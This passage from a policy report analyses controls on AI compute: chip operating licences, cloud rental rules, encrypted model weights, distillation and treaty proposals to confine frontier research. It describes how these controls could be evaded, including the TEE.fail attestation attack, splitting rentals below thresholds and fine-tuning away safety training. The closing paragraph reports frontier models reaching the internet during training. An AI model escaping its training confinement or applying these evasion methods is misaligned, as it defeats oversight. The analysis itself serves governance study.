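A firmware licence relies on a single check, so an attacker only has to bypass that one check. Petrie's 2025 design would build thousands of independent security blocks into each chip. Each block would control a small but necessary part of the chip, such as a switch that sends data left or right. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks and leave the circuits they control undamaged.

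When the chip starts, each block has an allowance of zero and generates a 128-bit random number. The chip collects these numbers, and the owner passes them to the issuer, which signs a licence for each. Each block then checks that its licence matches its number and that the signature fits a public key hardwired into the circuit. If both checks pass, the block adds to its allowance, which falls by one with each operation it permits. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls, and the resulting faults make the whole chip useless.

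The blocks in the main design hold no secrets, so an attacker who takes a chip apart learns nothing that would help to forge a licence. To physically rewire the blocks, an attacker would have to edit features smaller than most editing tools can resolve, thousands of times per chip. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret project with a billion dollars, trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He treats a government with its own chip engineers as a more ambitious test of the design.

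The estimated chip area is small. The signature check takes about 9,000 logic gates, which brings each block to just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need up to 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or about 0.5%. The estimate for communication looks less reliable. Petrie expects the random numbers to take up about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 numbers of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes per chip. That is still little data for one chip, but an isolated data centre with 100,000 chips would have to send out 16 gigabytes of unreadable numbers at every renewal, and its security staff could reasonably worry that other data was hidden in them.

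Having many blocks helps against physical attacks, but much less against a weakness they all share. A thief with the issuer's secret key could sign valid licences for every block, and a flaw in the signature circuit would affect every block that uses it. Petrie proposes mixing several types of block and giving each batch of chips different keys. Ansari points out that the blocks would also be exposed across the whole surface of the chip, with no single enclosure to protect them.

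The design exists only on paper. Its parts are available, including compact signature circuits and random number generators, but nobody has reported combining them in an AI chip. The area estimate is simple arithmetic and probably about right. Nobody will know how much work it takes to fit thousands of blocks into a crowded layout, or how often a faulty block would stop a legitimate chip, until somebody manufactures such a chip.

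### The dispute over kill switches

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the chips' "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. The US government had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

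But by August 12, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). This suggests that the mere possibility of a kill switch can hurt sales, though the size of the effect is unclear because the Chinese government also wants companies to buy Chinese chips. The suspicion persists even though the Chip Security Act would not let the US government demand a kill switch.

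Nvidia made its full case a few days after the summons, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could disable a huge number of machines at once. Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It also rejects the comparison with features that let people lock a lost phone, since the phone's owner chooses to use them. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

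Some of these points do not apply to the actual proposals. CNAS proposes licences mainly for specialised data-centre chips, so a scanner or a car with its own processor would not need one. A licence with a public design is also not a secret back door. The iPhone's security module, which CNAS (2024) cites as an example of good design, works whether or not the owner wants it to, and so does the firmware check on Nvidia's data-centre chips. Someone who stole Nvidia's signing key could write an update that disables chips, so part of the danger already exists. However, an owner can decline an update but could not stop a licence from expiring.

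The hacking argument is strongest against an off-switch that acts on command, because a thief with the secret key could shut down every chip the switch reaches. A thief with the key to an operating licence could only keep chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or block renewals for longer than the licences last. An operating licence is much safer against a sudden attack, but it still gives its issuer a great deal of power. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, since many governments would refuse to let another country hold that power over their chips.

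#### Licences that need several signatures

Proponents would divide this power among several parties. Petrie suggests that a chip could require signatures from, for example, two-thirds of the approved regulators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse", and proposes requiring several major states to approve any rule that chips enforce.

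How much protection this gives depends on the number of signatures. With five regulators, the possibilities include:

| Signatures required | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring everyone's consent makes forgery very difficult, but it also lets any one government shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign, the opposite of what a country afraid of foreign control would want. Majority rule is the better compromise, though it doesn't reassure a country that expects to be outvoted. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a party fails to respond.

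A government could also avoid the problem by using hardware that can prove what a chip has done but cannot stop it from running. That gives up the main advantage of a licence, which is that a smuggled chip eventually becomes useless.

### What a wrongful shutdown would cost

Nvidia gives no figure for the damage a wrongful shutdown would cause. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, stopping 100,000 of them for a day wastes $4.8 million of computing time, and stopping the equivalent of 1.7 million wastes about $82 million. These figures are a minimum because they leave out losses to the hospitals, banks and other businesses that depend on services running on those chips.

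The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 gives a better idea of the wider damage. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and delayed hospital treatment. Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated that the largest American companies alone lost $5.4 billion. The failure was an accident, and a licence system could also fail without being attacked. In 2019 Mozilla forgot to renew a certificate, and its Firefox browser disabled almost all of its users' add-ons.

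A permanent failure would be far worse. Petrie notes that if someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's key, the chips would never run again. A million chips at $25,000 each would become $25 billion of unusable hardware. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which lowers this risk but gives thieves more copies to look for.

Several measures would make a temporary outage less harmful. Licences could expire on different days, so an outage wouldn't stop every chip at once. Owners could keep spare licences on site, and chips could slow down at expiry instead of stopping. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But each measure also gives more time to an owner the issuer is trying to stop. Someone with a 29-day quota and one spare could keep running chips for almost two months. If a government wants to be able to halt a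 dangerous training run within a day, licences can last only about a day, and a day-long outage at the issuer would then stop honest owners too.

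## Limits in software: rented chips and model weights

Operating licences and location checks control a chip, but people can benefit from a chip without possessing it. They can rent it from abroad, or copy the weights of a model trained on it to another country within hours. Limits on moving hardware prevent neither, so governments depend on software, and on the companies that run it, to control rented use and model weights.

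### What a cloud company knows about its customers

A cloud company can ask who a customer is, who owns it and who will use the chips. It meters use for billing, and if it finds a breach, it can stop the work at once by closing the account. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could therefore keep records for regulators and enforce rules on AI.

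Even an invoice reveals something about what a customer did. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H200s for 30 days. At their full 16-bit speed, the chips could do at most:

**1,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP**

With 8-bit numbers the maximum is twice as high, still well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The provider can therefore rule out a training run above the threshold on those chips without looking at the customer's code. But it can't tell whether the customer rented another 5,000 chips elsewhere. Only someone with the records of all providers could calculate the customer's total.

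Providers know much less about what the chips are computing. Contracts and privacy law usually restrict them from reading customers' data, and some customers use "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner. Providers can still measure power use and network traffic. Weeks of steady load with heavy traffic between servers suggest training, while load that rises in the morning and falls at night suggests a service with human users. These signs don't show what a model is for, and they become less reliable as developers do more of their training by having models write text.

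Identity checks on cloud customers have the same weakness as checks on chip buyers, since a shell company can open an account and pass on its access. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. The department still had not finished the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty.

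### The US rule of November 2026

Until recently, US export rules mostly did not cover renting chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. BIS confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an H100 could therefore rent one in another country.

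BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on November 19. The rule still controls the chips rather than the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is headquartered there. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan.

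This duty applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and officials decide each application case by case. A data centre that starts to serve such companies after its chips have arrived needs a licence at that point. One that already served them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their favourable treatment.

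#### How much renting the rule still allows

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. This limit is fairly generous, since that many chips could complete a training run like DeepSeek-V3's in about five months. But a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years at 40% utilisation, so the threshold blocks frontier training in one place.

A customer could try to rent 700 chips in each of ten places. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as one system. That should stop a single provider from splitting one site into several on paper. It is less clear what happens if a customer rents from ten unrelated providers and connects the clusters itself, using the training methods that need little communication. Each provider might truthfully report that it was below the threshold.

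There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat. But recommenders and language models can run on the same chips, so a provider has to find out what its customer is computing, and that is what it is least able to see. A large Chinese video or shopping company needs recommenders and may also be training a frontier model.

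The rule adds no technical control. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centres serving companies in the embargoed countries must identify their end users. The government relies on the providers' own checks, though it can cut off chip supplies to a careless provider. A bill that has passed the House of Representatives would extend the export control law itself to remote access, as would part of the December defence bill.

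### Megaspeed

The rule came out days after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. US authorities suspect that it also diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

These are separate allegations. If Megaspeed's chips stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers used them remotely, much of the business may have been legal at the time, although since 2023 US rules had restricted shipments of chips bought on behalf of Chinese companies. If the chips went to China without a licence, that was smuggling.

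Internal records obtained by Reuters show how large the rental market had become. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, describes 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 worth $13.3 billion in total. One entry is a refundable $2.12 billion deposit from Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, for 615 computing systems. At about $3.4 million each, the systems were probably whole racks. If each held 72 Blackwell chips, as Nvidia's standard rack does, slightly more than four racks would reach the new threshold.

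The total overstates the business because it includes loans, deposits, amendments and overlapping transactions, as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes. Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had filled or who used the equipment, and the records do not show any hardware reaching China.

Refusal of service can work slowly. According to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Yet in July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, recorded an $804 million order for 249 Blackwell systems from Aivres, a California server maker. The systems may never have arrived, but a chip designer's refusal to sell does little if the buyer can still get servers with those chips from another company.

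Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on November 23, 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the data centre operator DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix by December 3. A company that depends on someone else's building and power supply can lose both quickly, but DayOne acted only after the US government did.

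Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also resigned in November after reports about his ties to Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, but Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Reuters could not verify the reports. The Treasury had meanwhile accused Commerce of acting too late on Megaspeed. In its press release on the new rule, BIS (2026) said the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that unprecedented in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* and took it as a sign that Commerce, which now decides on the licences, had resisted.

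### Three ways to give people a model

Model developers face a similar choice about how much control to keep. They can publish the weights, keep them on their own servers and offer access to the model over the internet, or give customers an encrypted copy that runs only on approved chips.

| | Downloadable weights | Weights on the owner's servers | Encrypted weights on approved chips |
|---|---|---|---|
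| Who has a usable copy | Anyone | The owner | Nobody outside the protected hardware, if it works |
| Can the owner cut off a user? | No | Yes, at once | Yes, when the chip next needs the key |
| Can users retrain the model freely? | Yes | No | Only as the approved program allows |
| Who sees the user's questions | Only the user | Usually the owner | Only the user, if the program keeps them private |
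| Main weakness | No recall | Theft from the owner | Physical attack by the user |

Keeping weights on a server works only as long as nobody steals them. A 2024 RAND study on securing model weights listed 38 ways to steal them, from bribing an employee to breaking in through a supplier's software. A model's answers can also reveal a little about its weights. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover one complete layer of two small OpenAI models by sending carefully chosen queries. They did not recover the rest of either model.

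Encrypted weights are meant for customers who want to run a model on their own premises, such as a bank that won't send its data to an AI company, or for model owners who don't trust the data centres they rent.

### How encrypted weights work

The usual design builds on confidential computing, which the H100 and later Nvidia chips support:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key on its own server.
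2. The customer downloads the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
3. The customer's machine starts in confidential mode and sends the owner a signed statement about its chips, firmware and program (attestation).
4. The owner's server checks that the hardware is genuine, that the software is an approved version and that the customer is still entitled to the model.
5. If so, it sends the key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open.
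6. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area. Questions go in and answers come out, but the customer can't read the weights.
7. When the machine shuts down, it loses the key and has to ask again at the next start.

The approved program matters as much as the encryption, because the customer could export the weights if the program had a function for doing so. The last step resembles an operating licence, except that a refusal disables only one model, and the chip can still do other work. A customer could avoid asking for the key again by never switching the machine off, so an owner who wants to be able to withdraw the model has to make the key expire.

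#### What it costs in speed

Confidential mode slows chips only slightly when a model is just answering questions. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on H100s, which shrank as the chips handled more and longer requests. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way between the host computer and the chip. Nvidia engineers measured that connection at about 4 GB/s in confidential mode, so 140 GB of weights would take about 35 seconds to load. After that, the weights stay in the chip's memory, and little more than text has to cross the connection.

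Training can be far slower in confidential mode. Lee and colleagues tested four chips in a 2025 study of distributed training and found that each step took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case, because the chips had to encrypt and check their gradients every time they exchanged them. Nvidia has since added encryption to the direct links between its Blackwell chips and advertises nearly the same speed with and without it, so the figures for older chips probably overstate the slowdown on new ones. For someone selling access to a finished model, the slowdown was already small in 2025.

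#### How well it withstands attack

Physical attacks are a bigger problem than speed. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the server processors that work alongside AI chips. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they put a probe between the processor and its memory. The memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and the researchers used these patterns to work out secret keys, including keys for signing attestation statements.

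Someone with such a key can forge the statement in step 3, so the owner's server sends the decryption key to a machine that only appears to be protected. The researchers showed that they could also use the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential mode without breaking the Nvidia chip itself.

Intel and AMD replied that these protections don't cover physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud company whose customers fear a dishonest administrator or a hacker. But a customer who runs encrypted weights on their own premises has the machine, the time and perhaps a strong reason to open it. Encrypted weights therefore look useful in data centres that the owner or an inspector can monitor, but they aren't yet secure enough for sending a frontier model to a government that wants to copy it.

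### The export control on weights

For almost two years, US export rules included a control on model weights that no developer ever had to obey. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January, mainly set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but it also added the first export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Exporting these weights would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on American chips.

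The control did not cover models whose weights the developer had published, or closed models weaker than the best published one. This made sense, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. But it meant that any company in the world could narrow the control by publishing a strong enough model.

Developers would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies and American allies had protested, mostly about the chip quotas. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the approach "poorly calibrated" and objected that it covered a vast range of mainstream products regardless of use (SIA, 2025). The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence about whether a control on weights alone could work.

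The weights control stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed it along with most of the rest. The remote-access rule that replaced them restricts who may use large numbers of chips to train a model, but not where the finished weights may be sent.

### Models that anyone can download

Published model weights are the clearest case in which no limit on access can help. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta's takedown requests removed some copies, but not those already on people's computers. Weights released intentionally spread faster, because developers put the files on public sites and thousands of people download them.

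Terms of use deter companies that fear a lawsuit, but they do not stop a model from running. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safety training by training the model further until it stops refusing requests.

A limit lasts longer when the developer keeps dangerous information out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models still lacked most of that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore it. But they could use such information when somebody put it in the prompt, so the method only helps if the information is hard to find elsewhere.

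After a model's weights are published, chip controls can still limit how widely people use the model, since a country short of chips can run fewer copies. But no plausible control will keep a determined group from getting the few dozen chips that one copy needs, so chip controls can't ensure that nobody uses the model for harm.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The strong model's weights never leave the server, so neither encrypting the weights nor controlling their export prevents distillation.

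Distillation can take very little data and computing time. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an openly available model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions, with reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. Since 1,000 examples cannot have taught the model much mathematics, they mostly taught it to make better use of what it had already learned in a far more expensive training run. Distillation therefore does not replace that run.

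A provider can look for distillation in its logs, but the questions used for it often resemble ordinary use. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer might well reach. To catch such a campaign, the provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are behaving alike. It can also hide the model's reasoning and show only the final answer, but this makes the output less useful to honest customers as well as for training.

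On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so the dispute is partly about fake accounts and broken contracts.

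People also disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more plausible, because published work such as DeepSeek's shows a lot of original engineering, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much each factor contributed. If the official is right, a service that American companies were selling to the public undercut the US government's chip controls.

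### How long software limits last and how easily they can change

A limit in a rental service lasts only as long as the provider enforces it, and a provider may be careless, dishonest, or eager for the business. Fuses burned into a chip keep working no matter who owns the chip. Encrypted weights fall in between, because they rely both on hardware the customer has and on a key server the customer doesn't control.

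Software limits are much easier to correct than limits built into chips. A cloud company that wrongly closes a hospital's account can reopen it within minutes. BIS can raise or lower its 12 million TPP threshold by publishing a new rule, and it is taking comments on the current rule until January 19, 2027. If the government had built the January 2025 rule into chips, factories would have kept making chips with the old limits long after May. Ansari estimates that developing a new hardware control takes 18 months to four years, and replacing a bad one would take roughly as long.

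However, a developer can't take back weights that have been published or leaked, though it can publish private weights later. When researchers disclose an attack like TEE.fail, the owner of encrypted weights can refuse keys to every vulnerable machine, but anyone who has already used the attack to copy the weights has a copy that needs no key.

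## Proposals to confine frontier AI research

Because nobody can take back published weights, several authors want governments to step in earlier by confining the most advanced AI research, much as governments allow work on the deadliest viruses only in special laboratories. Developers could do research above a set threshold only at approved sites and on chips that nobody can move or speed up without permission. The results could not leave those sites freely.

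The plans combine limits that already exist separately, such as operating licences and caps on links between chips. They are mainly meant to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks, because their proponents think nobody yet knows how to control it. No government has adopted any of these plans.

### Five plans

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes limits on the total computation behind an AI model and the speed at which an AI system may run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues,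 would channel all frontier development through a single international body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a "pause button", a set of controls that would stop all training above a fixed amount of computation.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a different arrangement, in which the US government brings the development of human-level AI into one project under its control. She takes no position on whether the government should do this, and asks only how to make such a project less dangerous.

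*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds and enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the first four of these.

| Plan | Forbidden above | Supervised above | Who decides | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | National agencies, later also an international one | New firmware, and regular permission for large clusters |
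| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP or 16 H100s | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | Monitored sites within 120 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | A licensing authority | A register of locations |
| Pause button | 10^25 FLOP | No number | Regulators, with an expert panel | A global registry |
| Central US project | No number | No number | A board with legal authority | The government could take over the supply |

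### Where the lines fall

The highest and lowest limits on training differ by a factor of 1,000. When Aguirre published his plan in March 2025, no developer had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP, so his cap would not have stopped anyone immediately. But by the end of that year, OpenAI could have reached 10^27 FLOP in about 17 days if it had put all its compute into one training run at 40% utilisation.

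Scher and colleagues set their limit at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models but could not train one further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect better training methods to make models of any given size more capable. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, and the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under it.

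The pause-button plan falls between the two. An expert panel would revise its limit when a new model matched the test results of earlier ones with less computation. This ties the limit to evidence, but tests of AI models are still imprecise, so the plan also calls for a large safety margin.

In the *Appendixes* to his essay, Aguirre counts towards his cap of 10^27 FLOP both the training itself and the computation used to prepare the training data. If a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, the larger model's training counts too. In principle, this stops developers from avoiding the cap by training on text another model wrote. But he does not count trial models that people have examined and discarded. The cap therefore restricts the finished model more than the research that leads to it, because a laboratory could use many times 10^27 FLOP on experiments as long as the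 model it kept stayed below the cap.

### Who approves a training run

The draft treaty has the strictest procedure. Before a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over its training code, give supervised access to all its data and estimate how much computation the run will use. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the site, and either can refuse. They also check that the developer uses only techniques from an approved list. A technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

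This would create a lot of work for inspectors. A cluster of 1,000 H100s performs 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours at 40% utilisation, so universities and small companies would regularly need approval from two foreign powers for fairly ordinary experiments. The treaty allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and these would probably be needed often.

Aguirre would automate more of this. Each fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on the chips' activity and requests for more computation. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chips. This is easier to set up than an inspectorate, but the manufacturer would have to police its own customers.

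In a central US project, a board of technical experts would decide whether to train a new model or give an existing one more freedom to act. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding. Both the technical staff and the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough, before the project could continue. Staff would also report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased compute by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a specified list. She notes that the companies' own testing intervals ranged from every doubling of compute, adjusted for better algorithms, at OpenAI to every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind.

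### What happens to existing chips

Aguirre believes that manufacturers could add many of his controls to chips already in use through software and firmware updates, and build stronger versions into later generations. Scher and colleagues object that owners could decline such updates, so their treaty starts with physical control of the chips.

Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed this limit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Members would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could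 declare good chips broken and hide them.

Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold Llama 3.1 at 16 bits per weight. A private owner could therefore still run a large published model without supervision.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this is the only one of the eight proposals that would gather chips into monitored facilities. They list no measures for finding hidden chips in either Aguirre's plan or the pause-button plan. A country could comply with the visible parts of either plan and keep a secret cluster, unless another agreement provided a way to find it.

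Gathering chips also gives a government a large stock ready to use if it leaves the treaty. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP within seven hours of expelling the inspectors and reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. If members instead dismantled their chips and chip factories, a government might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. The proposal keeps the chips and relies on other members to notice a breach and respond. Knowing where the chips are would make them easier to disable, but the other governments would have only weeks to decide how to respond.

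### What a speed cap adds

Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is easier to picture as a number of chips:

**10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s at full 16-bit speed**

By the same calculation, the cap in Miotti and colleagues' plan is about 10,000 H100s.

A limit on training computation restricts how capable a model can become through training, but not what people do with the finished model. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre proposes a speed cap on how much a running system of connected models and other software can compute per second. His main worry is a runaway process in which AI rapidly develops into superintelligence. A speed cap would give people more time to notice this and intervene.

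#### A slow, long training run

A speed cap alone does not stop a developer who is willing to wait. With 100,000 H100s, just within Aguirre's speed limit, a developer would reach 10^27 FLOP in 290 days at 40% utilisation and 10^28 FLOP in about eight years. Only the cap on total computation forbids the longer run. With 10,000 chips, even 10^27 FLOP would take about eight years, so capping training clusters at 10^19 FLOP/s would have much of the effect of a total cap until developers were willing to wait that long.

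Scher and colleagues propose limiting the size of unmonitored clusters so that a secret training run would take a long time, giving inspectors more chance to detect it. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

But 100 such clusters working together could finish the training run in about a week. This would be illegal under the treaty, which counts chips working on one task as a single cluster even if they are in different places. The treaty also restricts research on training models on scattered chips outside monitored sites. Neither rule slows the combined run, so inspectors would have to discover within days that the clusters were connected.

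#### Many copies of a finished model

A speed cap would limit how many copies of a model can work together, which a training cap would not. For example, a model that has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so one copy writing 50 tokens per second uses about 10^14 FLOP/s. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow up to one million such copies to work together.

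A million copies is still far more than the research staff of any AI company. To keep the number of cooperating copies below 1,000, the limit would have to be 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed cap. A regulator who counted the chips' peak speed instead of the operations they actually performed would allow fewer copies, because chips seldom reach their peak while generating text. The cap would also do almost nothing to slow a single copy of this model, which would use only a fifty-thousandth of the allowance even at 1,000 tokens per second. Aguirre's cap is therefore better understood as a backstop against extremely large systems than as a way to keep AI working at a human pace.

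The regulator must also decide which copies of a model belong to the same system. If OpenAI still used half of its compute for inference at the end of 2025, its models were running on the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s, more than eight times the cap, but most copies were answering unrelated questions. Aguirre's definition counts all the computation that could have affected a particular output, so it groups copies that share their results but not copies serving separate customers. He also offers a simpler approximation, the total speed of the cluster running the model. Under that measure, a busy chatbot could exceed the cap without doing anything the cap is meant to prevent.

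Using the exact definition would require the regulator to know which copies had exchanged information, which is much harder than counting chips. The definition also stops tracing the computation wherever a person has significantly changed the input, so a company might divide one huge system into several smaller ones and pay employees to edit the messages between them. That would at least slow the system to the speed of its editors, which is part of the cap's purpose.

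### Keeping the results inside

If researchers find a way to train equally capable models with less computation, anyone who learns the method can do more with the chips that the rules leave unsupervised. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on faster AI chips and on how to manufacture them. Members could not publish, teach or fund prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI in general.

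The nearest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. Scher and colleagues note that American courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows this for private research. It would also be harder to define which research to restrict for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a better training method for a medical model may work just as well for a general one. Scher and colleagues leave that definition to a special division of the treaty's technical body.

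Thieves could also steal model weights from a site, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that it may be impossible to protect weights from a determined government without state help. This is one of the better arguments for a central project, since a government can provide security that a company cannot buy. But a single project would also keep the most valuable weights in one place that thieves would know to target.

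### What laboratories already do

AI companies have begun to confine some of their own research, mainly to stop models from doing damage during training. After a series of incidents, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it would end internet access for frontier models during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A central system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

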